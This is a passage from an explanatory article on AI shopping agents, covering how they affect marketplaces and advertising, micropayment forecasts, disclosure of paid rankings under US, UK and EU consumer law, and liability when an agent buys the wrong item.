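The argument is strongest where an assistant has several good ways to fill an order. Immerman and Rodriguez accept that Amazon can bargain hard, because an assistant that can't buy from Amazon is less useful. In grocery delivery, Instacart has more to gain from new customers and is integrating with Muse. DoorDash doesn't seem to have lost many big orders to agents yet. According to an analyst's note quoted by MBI Deep Dives, early orders from agents were two-thirds smaller, while people who clicked through from chatbots placed bigger orders than usual.

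### Could open payments end advertising?

On 22 March 2026, a16z crypto promoted a more radical forecast, an essay in which Sam Ragsdale, co-founder of Merit Systems, argued that open payment protocols would replace advertising. The date and his position come from ForkLog. Ragsdale's argument goes like this:

1. The early web had no practical way to charge a cent for a page, because card payments carried fixed fees of tens of cents.
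2. Advertisers paid instead, in return for a chance to distract the reader.
3. Agents read pages for people and don't get distracted, so the ads lose their value.
4. Digital currencies now make very small payments cheap, so agents can pay sites directly through protocols such as x402.

The fourth step is plausible for data and other online services, where a price of one cent makes sense. Ragsdale's essay promotes AgentCash, a product that lets agents make such payments, so he has an interest in this claim. Agents weren't spending much at the time. ForkLog reports that Noah Levin, a venture partner at a16z, said earlier in March that agents' real transaction volume was a fifteenth of what Bloomberg had estimated.

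The third step is the weak one. Experiments by Allouah and colleagues suggest that a seller could still influence agents by buying a better position on the page, even though agents may not get distracted. In Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), retail consultant Katherine Black expects ads to become less emotional and more like an auction, with sellers bidding to be included or to offer the lowest price. Bidding on price would help Ben, but bidding for inclusion could prevent his agent from seeing the best pair.

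Even a complete switch to agents would not settle how an agent's maker earns money. Mobile Dev Memo's *The Prosperous Society, Part 2* argues that advertising will outlast other revenue models because bids contain private information about what a customer is worth to each seller, and because it works across products with very different profit margins. A 2% fee that a software seller might barely notice could hurt a grocer. But a seller may bid high because its product suits the customer or because the product is overpriced, and the agent can't tell which from the bid alone.

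Ads could become more valuable as long as most people still do their own buying. Andrew Lipsman, an independent analyst, told Marketplace that the people ads still reach are ready to buy.

### Where agents spend the money

The spending data in Moore and Moore's second article allow a rough test of both forecasts. EconoTimes reports that nearly a third of the spending at the 50 merchants where agents spent most went to marketplaces and aggregators, sites that gather offers from many suppliers. Including retailers that also host other sellers raises the share to 46%, and adding conventional retailers that stock several brands raises it to 55%. The remaining 45% presumably went mostly to companies selling their own products or services.

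Expedia and Booking.com received the most spending, even though an agent could book directly with a hotel, so agents don't appear to have cut out the middleman. But Immerman and Rodriguez's argument is about profit. If Muse books a room through Expedia, Expedia gets the booking, while the hotels that paid for prominent listings may get nothing for their money, and spending data can't show that loss.

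Travel was the largest category of agent spending, and aggregators dominate travel, so the shares are little guide to how agents buy headphones. A fair test would compare the shares with how the same people spend without agents. If those people normally make half their purchases through marketplaces, a marketplace share of nearly a third would be a sharp fall. Amazon's ban on Muse has also probably lowered the marketplaces' share, and Expedia's deal with Meta may have raised Expedia's.

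Moore and Moore don't say what period the data cover, so it is hard to judge the effect of either. A sample that started in August would include weeks without Muse, while one that started in October would include none of its purchases at Amazon before the ban.

The ranking offers little support for Ragsdale's forecast, but it isn't designed to detect the tiny payments for data he has in mind. Most agent orders on Forter's network need no commerce protocol, so agents can already use ordinary cards to buy from shops that never negotiated with the agents' makers.

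### Steering the buyer

Consumer law already covers much of the problem of hidden payments. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in any medium. In a 2023 post called *The Luring Test*, FTC lawyer Michael Atleson wrote that people should know when an AI steers them towards a product because of a commercial relationship, and that AI output should clearly separate paid from unpaid results. The post was guidance, not a binding rule, and came out before agents like Muse.

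In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces a similar ban on misleading consumers or leaving out information they need. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide without going to court that a company broke consumer law, and to fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

European Union law is more specific, requiring companies that provide search results to consumers to disclose any payment made for a higher ranking, which can include a higher commission. The rule would cover the $15 payment for first place but probably not a uniform 2% fee. It doesn't fit agents well, though, because Ben may see one proposal instead of a ranking. A useful disclosure on his approval screen would state that Meta earns $15 from this shop and that another shop has the same headphones for $208.

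### When the agent buys the wrong thing

Ben usually can't cancel an order just because software placed it. Nearly every American state has adopted a law under which electronic agents can form a binding contract, even if no person reviewed what they did. If Ben approved the wrong headphones himself, he has an even weaker case.

Ben's right to return what he bought depends on where he lives. British and EU shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. American law has no general equivalent, so Ben relies on the shop's policy. That makes the agents' preference for shops with good return policies valuable to him. Stripe's Link also offers free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Webster (2026), in *As AI Assistants Fight Over Shoppers, Infrastructure Gets Paid Either Way*, thinks the best business in AI shopping may be handling payment, delivery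 and problems with orders.

American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. But if Ben's agent buys something without permission, the card company could argue that the limit doesn't apply because he authorized the agent when he set it up. Muse's single-use cards reduce the possible loss. According to UncoverAlpha, each card works only for one merchant, one amount and a limited time.

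Responsibility is harder to assign when the shop is honest and the agent makes a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's claim that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. But Air Canada both ran the chatbot and sold the ticket. If Muse tells Ben that headphones are waterproof when the shop's page says they aren't, the shop has done nothing wrong, and Ben's claim against Meta would depend on Meta's terms and on consumer laws that courts have hardly begun to apply to shopping agents.

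Meta says that Muse keeps a complete record of its actions, which could help settle such disputes. If the shop's page was wrong, the shop should pay for the return. If Muse misread a correct page, there is a stronger case for Meta paying than Ben, since Meta can correct the error for every user and he can't. Meta could at least refund its fee when a buyer returns something. The $4.36 wouldn't compensate Ben for much, but Meta would then have to find out which purchases people returned.
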